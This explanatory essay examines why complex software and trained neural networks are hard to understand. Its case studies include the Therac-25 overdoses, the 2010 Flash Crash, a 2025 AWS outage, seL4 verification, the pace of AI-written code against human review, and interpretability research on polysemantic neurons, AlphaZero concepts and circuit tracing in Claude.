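The screen showed the correct prescription, but the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual didn't explain. She pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did after minor stops. The first shot had given the patient an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the 180 his doctor had prescribed.

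AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the malfunction and told the clinic that the machine could not overdose a patient. The clinic put it back into service, and within days it fatally overdosed a second patient. The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator had never seen the code, but they repeated her keystrokes until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL could reproduce it only after Hager explained that the typing had to be fast.

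A second fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The software used a counter to record whether it still had to check the position of the equipment. Zero meant that no check was necessary, and a repeating routine added one on each pass. The counter could only go up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could fire with the equipment in the wrong place. Any programmer can easily understand the fault once somebody points it out, and AECL fixed it by storing a fixed number instead of adding one.

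The case fits Perrow's theory only partly. Two routines interacted in a way the programmer hadn't foreseen, but AECL had also removed the hardware protection, left software faults out of its safety analysis and dismissed early reports of injury. The Therac-20's software had the same fault, but it only blew fuses there. Leveson and Turner warned against treating each bug as the cause, since fixing one bug leaves others in place.

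### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several percent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Two federal regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published their main findings on 30 September, nearly five months later. They concluded that a large investment firm had set off the worst of the fall at 2:32 pm by starting an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total.

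That program's rule was almost as short as the loan rule. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If other traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, it would aim to sell 900 in the next, and if they exchanged 50,000, it would aim for 4,500. Its designers presumably took heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers.

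That afternoon, high-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. This trading raised the volume even though the market had few real buyers left, so the selling program sold faster.

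At 2:45:28 the exchange's safeguard stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The price steadied and then began to rise. Individual shares took longer to recover, and some sold for a penny and others for $100,000 before the market settled. The safeguard worked even though nobody yet knew what was happening. In Perrow's terms, it loosened the coupling by giving potential buyers, both people and programs, time to return.

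Each firm probably understood its own program quite well, but nobody understood the whole market that afternoon, because nobody had designed it or could see everyone's orders. The official account didn't settle what caused the crash. The exchange's owner, CME Group, replied that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based near London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing such orders, but how much he contributed to the crash is still open to dispute.

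### The Amazon Web Services outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, part of AWS failed in northern Virginia, disrupting Snapchat, Signal and several British banks. The failure began with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the Domain Name System, the internet's address book, and AWS had automated the updates to those addresses.

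Amazon's own summary of the event describes a race condition. One program regularly wrote new plans for which addresses to list, and three copies of a second program put the plans into effect. There were three so that the system would keep working if one of them failed. On this occasion:

1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, and then became unusually slow.
2. A second copy put a much newer plan into effect and started deleting old ones.
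3. The slow copy finally reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the newer plan with its own, since it had made its check long before.
4. The second copy deleted that plan because it was old, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

The automation couldn't repair the empty record, so engineers had to do it by hand. The outage began at 11:48 pm. By 12:38 am they had found that the address record was the problem, and they restored it at 2:25 am. But the system that manages Amazon's rented servers depended on DynamoDB and had lost track of many of those servers. When DynamoDB came back, that system had such a large backlog that it made no progress. Amazon's engineers had no established procedure for this, and full recovery took until the afternoon.

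This failure fits Perrow's theory better than the Therac-25 does. AWS had skilled staff, and nobody seems to have been reckless. The extra copies that protected the system against one kind of failure also made the race possible, much as Perrow would have expected. Amazon's engineers knew the intended design very well and found the immediate problem in less than an hour, but before that night they hadn't known that this order of events could happen.

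### What can anyone prove about a program?

When people can't try every case, they can't always rely on a program to read the code and determine what it will do. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no general procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether its behavior has a given property, such as approving at least one applicant. This result, known as Rice's theorem, applies to any property of behavior that some programs have and others lack.

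The proof relies on Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually finishes. If one existed, somebody could write a program that applied the procedure to itself and then did the opposite of the prediction. A checker that could always tell whether a program approves at least one applicant would give us such a procedure. For any program P, somebody could write a new program that first runs P with its output switched off and then approves everybody. The new program approves someone only if P finishes, so the checker would reveal whether P finishes.

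The theorem rules out only a procedure that always gives a correct answer for every program. People can still be sure of some things about software, though the theorem is sometimes cited as if they couldn't. A checker can give correct answers for many programs if it is allowed to answer "don't know" for others, and programmers use such tools every day. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle somebody could go through them all, though we have seen how long that takes with only 60 settings.

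People can also prove things about a particular program, especially if they write it with the proof in mind. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program may touch. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof that its code always behaves as a mathematical specification requires. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The computer-checked proof ran to some 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, roughly nine of which went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Writing the kernel itself had taken about two person-years.

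People using the kernel had found 16 faults in its code before the proof began in earnest, and work on the proof uncovered another 144. The designers had made the kernel easier to reason about. It ran on a single processor and mostly ignored interruptions while it worked, so they had far fewer possible orders of events to consider.

In 2009 the proof's assumptions included a correct compiler, correct assembly code and hardware that works as described. Later work removed the need to assume a correct compiler for some processors. Hardware is still a serious assumption. In 2018 researchers showed that many common processors leak secrets through side effects of techniques that make them faster. The kernel's original proof didn't cover such leaks. The specification could also be wrong, and then the proof would show only that the code matches a mistaken specification.

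To rely on seL4, people need to understand its specification and trust the program that checked its proof, but they don't need to know all 200,000 lines of the proof. They can understand the kernel's behaviour well without following its mechanism step by step. A proof like this might have saved the Therac-25's patients if somebody had specified that the strong beam must never fire without the target. It couldn't have prevented the Flash Crash, because there was no specification of the market to check against.

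### When an AI writes the code

Programmers now often direct an AI that writes the code for them. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026 (Business Standard, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Both companies sell AI coding tools, and both figures are their own. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic doesn't define a "contribution" in its stock market prospectus and acknowledges there that no third party has verified several of its operating figures.

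The amount of code probably matters more than the exact share. Anthropic also says that its engineers each contributed, on average, more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who could reread her day's code in ten minutes in 2024 would now need seven and a half hours. AI agents also ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, in 11 days. The job involved 535,496 lines of code, which would take a reviewer reading 400 lines an hour about 33 working weeks. Proving the code correct at the seL4 team's rate would take more than 1,200 person-years, unless AI also makes proofs much less work.

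*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their output with AI. The developers submit each change as a "pull request", which colleagues can read and comment on before it becomes part of the product. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had roughly tripled since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown by only half.

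The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Because the volume of changes also grew, the number without a written human comment roughly quadrupled. Automated reviewers took over much of the work, and their coverage rose from about 19% to 84%. Open-source projects may be going the same way. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review.

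The company that He and colleagues studied didn't have to undo changes more often than before, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues note that this measure misses many defects. Review also spreads knowledge of the code through a team, and counting undone changes doesn't measure whether fewer people now know how the product works.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, measured understanding directly. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks using a Python library that was new to them. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the full answer, and half worked without one. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of about 50% for the group with AI and 65% for the group without. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which ask people to find what is wrong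 with a piece of code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. How people used the AI also seems to matter. The four participants who had it write everything scored 39% on average, while two who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it scored 86%. These groups are far too small to settle anything, and the participants chose their own way of working, so the more curious ones might have scored well anyway.

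The experiment tested how well people learned a new library within about an hour, not whether an experienced engineer understands a large system that AI agents wrote for her over several months. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents because people spend less time working out what to ask. This is plausible, and people have long had the same worry about pilots who rely on autopilot, but the experiment can't confirm it.

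Some evidence points the other way. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested in a randomised trial whether code written with AI help is harder for other developers to change later and, according to He and colleagues, found no added difficulty. The two results could both be true, because the code may be clear to a stranger who reads it even though the person who submitted it never did. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used the chatbot regarded only 45% of the code they handed in as their own, compared with 81% for students who could use only Google.

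Some people at the leading AI companies say they now read little code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are anecdotes, and Selsam's job may differ from that of an engineer who runs a payment system. Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output may overwhelm human overseers long before any of it is too difficult for an expert to understand.

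Naur's programmers had a theory of their program, which they took with them when they dispersed. If an AI writes the code and a person approves it unread, there may never have been anyone who knew why it was written that way. Lumbroso points out that a person can satisfy a rule requiring approval without understanding anything about what they approve. According to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told investors that it doesn't expect to be able to let Claude build successive frontier models safely on its own without meaningful human oversight or understanding. To check for that understanding, Bodkin and colleagues would have independent auditors question staff about their own work, without help from an AI. Any work that staff couldn't explain would be halted.

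## Why is a trained network hard to read when every number in it is visible?

An engineer who has lost track of code that an AI wrote can still open the file and read lines such as "if missed_payments > 2". A trained network's file contains only numbers. She can see all of them, but she may still be unable to read the network because there are too many, because individual neurons respond to several concepts, or because the network uses concepts she doesn't have. These difficulties are separate, and researchers have made some progress on each.

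### A trillion numbers

The largest language models now have more than a trillion parameters. Reading a trillion of them at one per second would take about 31,700 years, so any account of such a model that a person can use has to leave out nearly everything.

Leaving things out of an explanation usually makes it less accurate. "It refuses people who miss payments" is a short account of the lender's network, and it may be right about most applicants. Adding "unless they have lived in one house for fifteen years" makes the account longer and right about a few more. An engineer could keep adding exceptions until her account matched the network on every applicant, but by then it might be as long as the network and no easier to read.

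How accurate a short account of a network can be depends on whether the network has any structure. Suppose a machine decides loans from twenty yes-or-no facts, which allow 1,048,576 different applicants. If the machine approves anyone with at least twelve facts in their favour, one short sentence describes all its answers exactly. If someone had instead chosen each answer by tossing a coin, an exact account would have to list about a million answers. A short, rough account would be almost useless, because there are far more possible lists of answers than short descriptions. For almost every machine filled in this way, no description of up to 1,000 characters would give the right answer for more than 55% of applicants.

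A trained network that works must be more like the second machine, because it does well on cases outside its training data. Nobody could predict a new applicant's result from coin tosses made for old ones. So the old and new cases must share some pattern that the network has learned, though the pattern may not be short, and people may not have a word for it. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out finding it, because the engineer wants to read only one program.

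Structure also lets people study one part at a time. Suppose the sixty settings in the lender's old software fell into twenty groups of three, and no group affected another. A tester could then check the 8 combinations in each group, 160 in all, instead of about a billion billion. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this property decomposability and say it lets people reason about a model "without fitting the whole thing in our heads".

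People already summarise much bigger things than language models. The air in a room contains something like 10^27 molecules, and a heating engineer can learn most of what she needs to know from its temperature and humidity. She doesn't need to know where any particular molecule is going. But someone who oversees a network may well care about a rare case, and an average can hide it. For example, an account of the lender's network that is right about 99% of applicants might be wrong about every applicant over eighty.

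The same problem affects how researchers score their explanations of language models. They often replace part of the model with a simplified copy and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. Bushnaq argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that this can make an explanation look much better than it is. A copy that captured only 10% of the model's features might raise the usual measure of error by only a fraction of a unit. He adds that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is far worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, though they look the same on an ordinary graph.

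### Five features in two neurons

Even a short account of a network has to refer to its parts, and neurons are the obvious candidates. A network would be easier to read if each neuron stood for one thing. Some neurons in image networks do, such as for the colour red or a dog's snout, but Elhage and colleagues wrote that such neurons seemed rare in large language models. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

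Superposition is the best-known explanation. When a network has more features to represent than neurons, the features share neurons, and the network sometimes mixes them up. The smallest interesting case has two neurons and five features, such as five facts about a loan applicant.

The values of two neurons give a point on a flat sheet of paper. The network can therefore give each of the five features its own direction on the sheet, spaced 72° apart. "Self-employed" points along 0° and sets the neurons to 1 and 0. "Moved recently" points along 72° and sets them to 0.31 and 0.95.

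To check for a feature, the next layer multiplies each neuron's value by that feature's own pair of numbers and adds the results. With one feature present, this gives the cosine of the angle between the two directions. With two present, the readings add up:

| Feature | Direction | Reading if the applicant is only self-employed | Reading if she is self-employed and has a guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
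| Self-employed | 0° | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Moved recently | 72° | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Has a guarantor | 144° | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Rents her home | 216° | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Has a student loan | 288° | 0.31 | −0.50 |

In the first case, the two neighbouring features each read 0.31 although neither is present. The network can remove this interference with a threshold, by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing any negative result with zero. Only "self-employed", the feature that is present, still has a positive reading.

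The threshold makes the second case worse. It removes the two features that are present, which each read 0.19, and keeps "moved recently", which reads 0.62. The network therefore treats a self-employed woman with a guarantor as someone who has just moved house. The same happens with five of the ten possible pairs. Two neighbouring features cause no trouble, because each strengthens the other's reading.

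A network can still perform well if such mistakes are rare. If each feature is present in 1% of applicants, independently of the others, about one applicant in a thousand has two or more of them, compared with nearly half if each is present in 30%. When Elhage and colleagues trained a small network of this kind on features that were often present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. Once the features were rare enough, it stored more of them by letting them overlap, but a version with no threshold step never stored features that way.

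Anyone who tries to read such a network one neuron at a time will be confused. The first neuron's value rises for people who are self-employed, have moved recently or have a student loan, and falls for the other two groups. In this example, there is no reason why these belong together. Readers would do better to read along the five directions, if they could find them. Many researchers now search for such directions with sparse autoencoders, second networks trained to separate the overlapping features.

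It is less clear that large models work this way. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in tiny networks with artificial data, and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a more realistic test, using features learned from ordinary text. The experimenters took a layer of 8,192 neurons, with a limit on how many could fire at once, and trained a layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate it. The smaller layer's normalised error was 0.078, where zero would be a perfect copy. This shows that a layer can approximate one eight times as wide, as superposition requires, but not that ordinary training produces the same arrangement.

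Neurons can also mix features when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Suppose a network stores two features in two neurons, but along directions at 45° and 135° instead of along the neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the two directions are perpendicular and so don't overlap. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives this as one of three ways neurons can mix features without superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact".

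### The cat-and-car neuron

The most famous mixed neuron is in InceptionV1, a 2014 network that recognises objects in images. It responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual reading, given in AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, was that the neuron just happened to respond to two unrelated things, because as far as anyone could tell, cats and cars shared no feature that would explain it.

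Nick Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the neuron well known. In October 2026, by then at the start-up Goodfire, he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay in which he says that he and most of the field had misread the neuron. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1's mixed neurons, and that people can study a network's own neurons without first untangling anything. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

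Cammarata had looked at the images that excite the cat-and-car neuron hundreds of times. This time he spent a few seconds asking what one thing they might all show, and saw that the neuron detects V shapes. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car from the right angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases are better evidence than the cats and cars, which suggested the explanation in the first place. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

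Cammarata thinks researchers went wrong partly by expecting neurons to match nouns. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as saying, "I used to think of neurons as human-shaped nouns". He now asks what a neuron lets through to the rest of the network and what it keeps out. After he stopped looking for nouns, he found more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect poses, such as one a dog and a car can share. He believes nobody had noticed these neurons before.

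He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gains related meanings during training, each developing from an earlier one. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last meanings would reasonably call the neuron a mixture.

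In another language model, he found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali and on web addresses encoded in Base64, which makes text look like random characters. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses, they contained words with "pr".

Cammarata and his colleagues once found almost no readable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. He now blames weak tools for examining the later layers and design faults that made those layers overflow. Engineers have since changed how they build deep networks to help them learn better. Cammarata reports that when he applied such changes, without altering the network's size or training data, he could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in that layer. If this holds up, it's strong evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1, because superposition predicts that a network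 short of neurons will stay tangled until it gets more.

The figures for language models need more care because they use different standards. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons. In 2023, researchers on an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started judged only 1.7% of them readable. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. A sample of that size should be within about four percentage points of the true share, so chance can't explain the difference. In the 2023 test, a language model wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers measured how well a model could predict the neuron's activity from that description alone. A neuron with one main meaning could still fail that test if the description was poor or the neuron often fired for other reasons.

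Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, a newer model from Alibaba, is higher. He counts the positive and negative ends of each neuron's activity separately and calls them poles. In a preliminary audit, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% had two related jobs. He did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Counting poles helps his case a little, because a neuron with one meaning at each end counts as two single-meaning poles but might be called mixed in a count of whole neurons. Reviewing the essay in his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz calls it important work but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

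### What a readable neuron leaves unexplained

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, as calling the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still seem to him to have mixed meanings.

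A loose definition is risky because a clever person can find something in common among almost any set of things. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, which is sympathetic to Cammarata, gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and warships, and suggests that they might all come from Italy. The neuron may detect Italian things, or this may just be a link that a clever person came up with. Researchers could test this by showing the network Italian and German shotguns and checking whether the neuron responds differently to them.

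Goodfire's promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out on 10 November 2026 and attempts something like this. It concludes that neurons are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable". Tigges and colleagues judge a short description by how well it predicts when the neuron fires, which is a better standard than whether it sounds right. They also compare neurons with random directions in the network, to check that their methods don't find meaning everywhere. The paper answers the complaint about loose definitions better than the need for independent checks, since all five authors, including Cammarata, are from Goodfire.

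Their paper also describes a neuron that responds to Colorado but has a rare second use connected with tornadoes. The short label "Colorado" would be accurate nearly all the time but would mislead anyone studying how the model handles storms.

Outside evidence on this point is mixed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tests how easily texts that excite one neuron can be told from texts that excite another, and does the same for features learned by a second network. Neurons did about as well as learned features when the test used only the texts that excited them most, but noticeably worse when it used texts from the whole range of their activity. This supports Nanda's suspicion, since people who study only a neuron's strongest responses will tend to think it cleaner than it is. The difference matters less if the weaker responses have no effect on the network's answer, as might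 be true of a faint reaction to a stray word. Many of the learned features also corresponded closely to single neurons, which counts somewhat against the view that neurons are the wrong thing to study.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. Its results mostly support Cammarata. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in a model from Meta fired for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases it helped the model produce the word "John".

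"At once" matters because a neuron could add one concept at one time and an unrelated one at another without breaking the 1% limit. Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. So even an engineer who can read each neuron may have to read many of them to find out how the model produces one fact.

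Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also doubts anyone could guarantee a complete picture of a network, even if every neuron had a perfect label. A neuron that detects pointed objects might be harmless alone but form part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks. According to HeadTopics, he argues that full understanding requires explaining how neurons connect into circuits.

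This worry has some force because Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 of these neurons in each, or about 1.6 million neurons, which form about 1.3 trillion pairs. If Cammarata still can't explain 2% of the poles, about 65,000 remain unexplained. Most pairs presumably don't matter, and he expects the work to get easier because each neuron that people understand narrows down what its neighbours could be doing. He compares the work to a crossword. The comparison is partly fair, but a finished crossword has one answer in each square, and nobody yet knows whether people could use a finished map of a model to predict what it will do next.

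The dispute is therefore mostly about how widely these encouraging results apply. The case that neurons in InceptionV1 mix features arbitrarily is much weaker than it was, and neurons in language models look more readable than most researchers believed a year earlier. These results improve our understanding of the mechanism, but an overseer who wants to understand the model's behaviour still needs to know what the neurons do together.

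### Concepts that people lack

A neuron can have a single clear function that no word describes. Cammarata's essay mentions one that tracks the sense of righteousness people feel when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. Most people recognize the feeling once somebody points it out, so they can understand the neuron without a name for it. A network might also rely on a pattern that nobody has ever noticed.

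Chess is a good place to look for such patterns, because programs play it far better than people and anyone can check who won. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself, without seeing any human games, to find out whether it had concepts that grandmasters lacked and whether grandmasters could learn them.

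They found and taught the concepts in four steps:

1. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that separated the two. They treated each such direction as a possible concept.
2. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept. If it then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind, they counted the concept as teachable.
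3. They kept teachable concepts that seemed to be new, meaning that AlphaZero's own games fitted them better than human games did.
4. They gave four top grandmasters positions to solve, showed them the lines AlphaZero preferred in those positions, and then tested them on new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

All four grandmasters did better on the second test. Nobody had a definition to give them, so they had to work out for themselves what the examples had in common. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that people lack but can grasp.

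The experiment is encouraging, but it involved only four people, and all of them saw AlphaZero's lines. Some of their improvement could have come from practice with unusual positions, and a group who practised without AlphaZero's help would have shown how much. An answer was counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so a grandmaster could improve by learning to predict its moves without understanding why they were good. The researchers had also discarded every concept that the weaker program couldn't learn. The experiment showed that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but it provides little evidence about the discarded ones.

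The physicist Mario Krenn worries about solutions in physics that physicists can't follow, and he has come close to seeing some. In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025), Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari described a program that searched for new arrangements of lasers and mirrors. They published fifty designs that outperformed the best existing plans in their simulations.

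Adhikari told *Quanta Magazine* that his team needed months to work out one of the program's tricks, an extra ring three kilometres long in which light circulated before it reached the detector. The ring reduced quantum noise by a method that Russian physicists had worked out on paper decades earlier. So people could understand the concept, but this group of experts couldn't recognise it at first sight, even though the blueprint showed them every mirror.

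Although the program was an ordinary search rather than a trained network, the physicists were in much the same position as the engineer with her file of numbers. They could check in a simulation that a design worked, but until they knew why, they couldn't easily judge what would happen if they changed it or used the same idea in another instrument. If each design took them three months to understand, all fifty would take more than twelve years, and the program could produce another fifty long before then.

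## How much of a model's decision can researchers reconstruct?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's internal numbers to work out what steps it performs. They look for circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together perform an identifiable step. They usually begin with candidate features, such as one that is active whenever an applicant has missed a payment. Then they trace how strongly each feature raises or lowers others on the way to the answer. They test the resulting hypothesis by changing a feature and running the network again.

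Until researchers test their label for a feature by suppressing that feature, they may have only a plausible explanation. If a lender's network has a feature for missed payments, suppressing it should make the network score applicants who missed payments like those who didn't, without changing how it treats income. If nothing changes, or if everything changes at once, the label was probably wrong.

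Researchers have carried this method almost to completion on one tiny network. With commercial language models, they have reconstructed only parts of some decisions.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a small network that had learned to add numbers from 0 to 112. The total wraps round at 113, as hours do at 12, so 100 + 50 makes 37. The network received each number as a bare symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 50 comes after 49. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

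The model had learned to place the numbers around circles. On one circle, each number is 14/113 of a turn past the number before it. Ignoring whole turns, 100 is at 44/113 of a turn and 50 is at 22/113. These add up to 66/113, the position of 37.

The network stores each position as a sine and a cosine, so it can't just add the angles. It uses an identity from school trigonometry instead:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

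For 100 and 50 this gives (−0.77 × 0.34) − (0.64 × 0.94) = −0.86, the cosine of the combined angle. A matching identity gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total, so the correct answer scores 1.

A single circle barely separates the correct answer from some of the wrong ones. The network therefore uses five circles, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113, and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, three of the possible answers to 100 + 50 score as follows:

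| Possible answer | Score on the first circle | Total over five circles |
|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | 1.40 |

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five circles made the network's errors much worse, while removing everything except the five circles reduced its error by 70%. They also replaced 433 of its 512 neurons with simple formulas based on these sines and cosines, and its accuracy stayed the same. The other 79 neurons fit the formulas less well, so the account is not quite complete, but it is about as good as any so far.

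The account also let the researchers see progress that did not show in the network's answers. The network first memorised its training examples, and it did badly on new pairs for thousands of rounds of training, even though the circles were already forming. Its answers on new pairs improved suddenly only later, as it shed what it had memorised. Even with this knowledge, the researchers had no general way to predict when the sudden improvement would come.

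Other networks that do the same sums can work differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier studies in which changing the training settings produced different circuits for the same task. An engineer who fully understands one network therefore can't assume she understands the next.

Networks that multiply looked much harder to read than those that add, because they seemed to use every possible circle at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent complexity to the researchers' choice of mathematics. If numbers are written as powers of the same base, they can be multiplied by adding their exponents. When numbers wrap round at 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, the network can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which wraps round to 5, just as 12 does. When the researchers looked for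 circles of exponents, they found a method nearly as tidy as the one for addition.

This is encouraging, because researchers may be able to read a seemingly unreadable network just by choosing better mathematics to describe it. But mathematicians fully understood both tasks before anyone trained a network on them, so the researchers knew roughly which patterns to look for. Nobody has a comparable theory of who repays a loan. Nanda and colleagues also did much of their analysis by hand, on a network with a single circuit, and thought larger models would need automated methods.

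### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to find features in larger models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activity in one layer as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Training rewards it for reproducing the original activity and penalises it for using many directions at once. Researchers then read the texts on which each direction is active and try to label it.

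In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers that used a close relative of this tool to trace Claude 3.5 Haiku, then its small commercial model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it. They trained a substitute for the model's neurons with 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on average for each token, a word or piece of a word. They then worked in five steps:

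1. They gave the model a prompt and recorded which features were active. Where the features failed to reproduce the model's own activity, they added the missing amount as an unexplained "error".
2. They calculated how much each feature contributed to later ones. A feature with a strength of 2 and a connection of 0.5 to another feature contributes 1 to it.
3. They discarded whatever contributed little to the answer. This typically left a tenth of the features and cost about 20% of the explained behaviour.
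4. They grouped similar features by hand, labelled the groups and drew a diagram of their connections.
5. They returned to the original model, suppressed or swapped a group, and checked whether the output changed as the diagram predicted.

The fifth step matters because the diagram describes the substitute, which might reach the same answer differently from the original model. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the diagram, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model combined two-step reasoning with a memorised shortcut.

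The model's method for adding 36 and 59 is stranger. One group of features estimates the size of the answer. These features represent adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and activate a feature for a sum near 92. Another group handles the last digit. It includes a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which works like an entry in a memorised addition table and activates features for sums that end in 5. The model answers 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

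Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6. The model then answered 98, which keeps the tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. They advise readers not to take these digit patterns too seriously. The results are better evidence that the model computes the sum's size and last digit along separate paths than that it follows any exact rule for the last digit.

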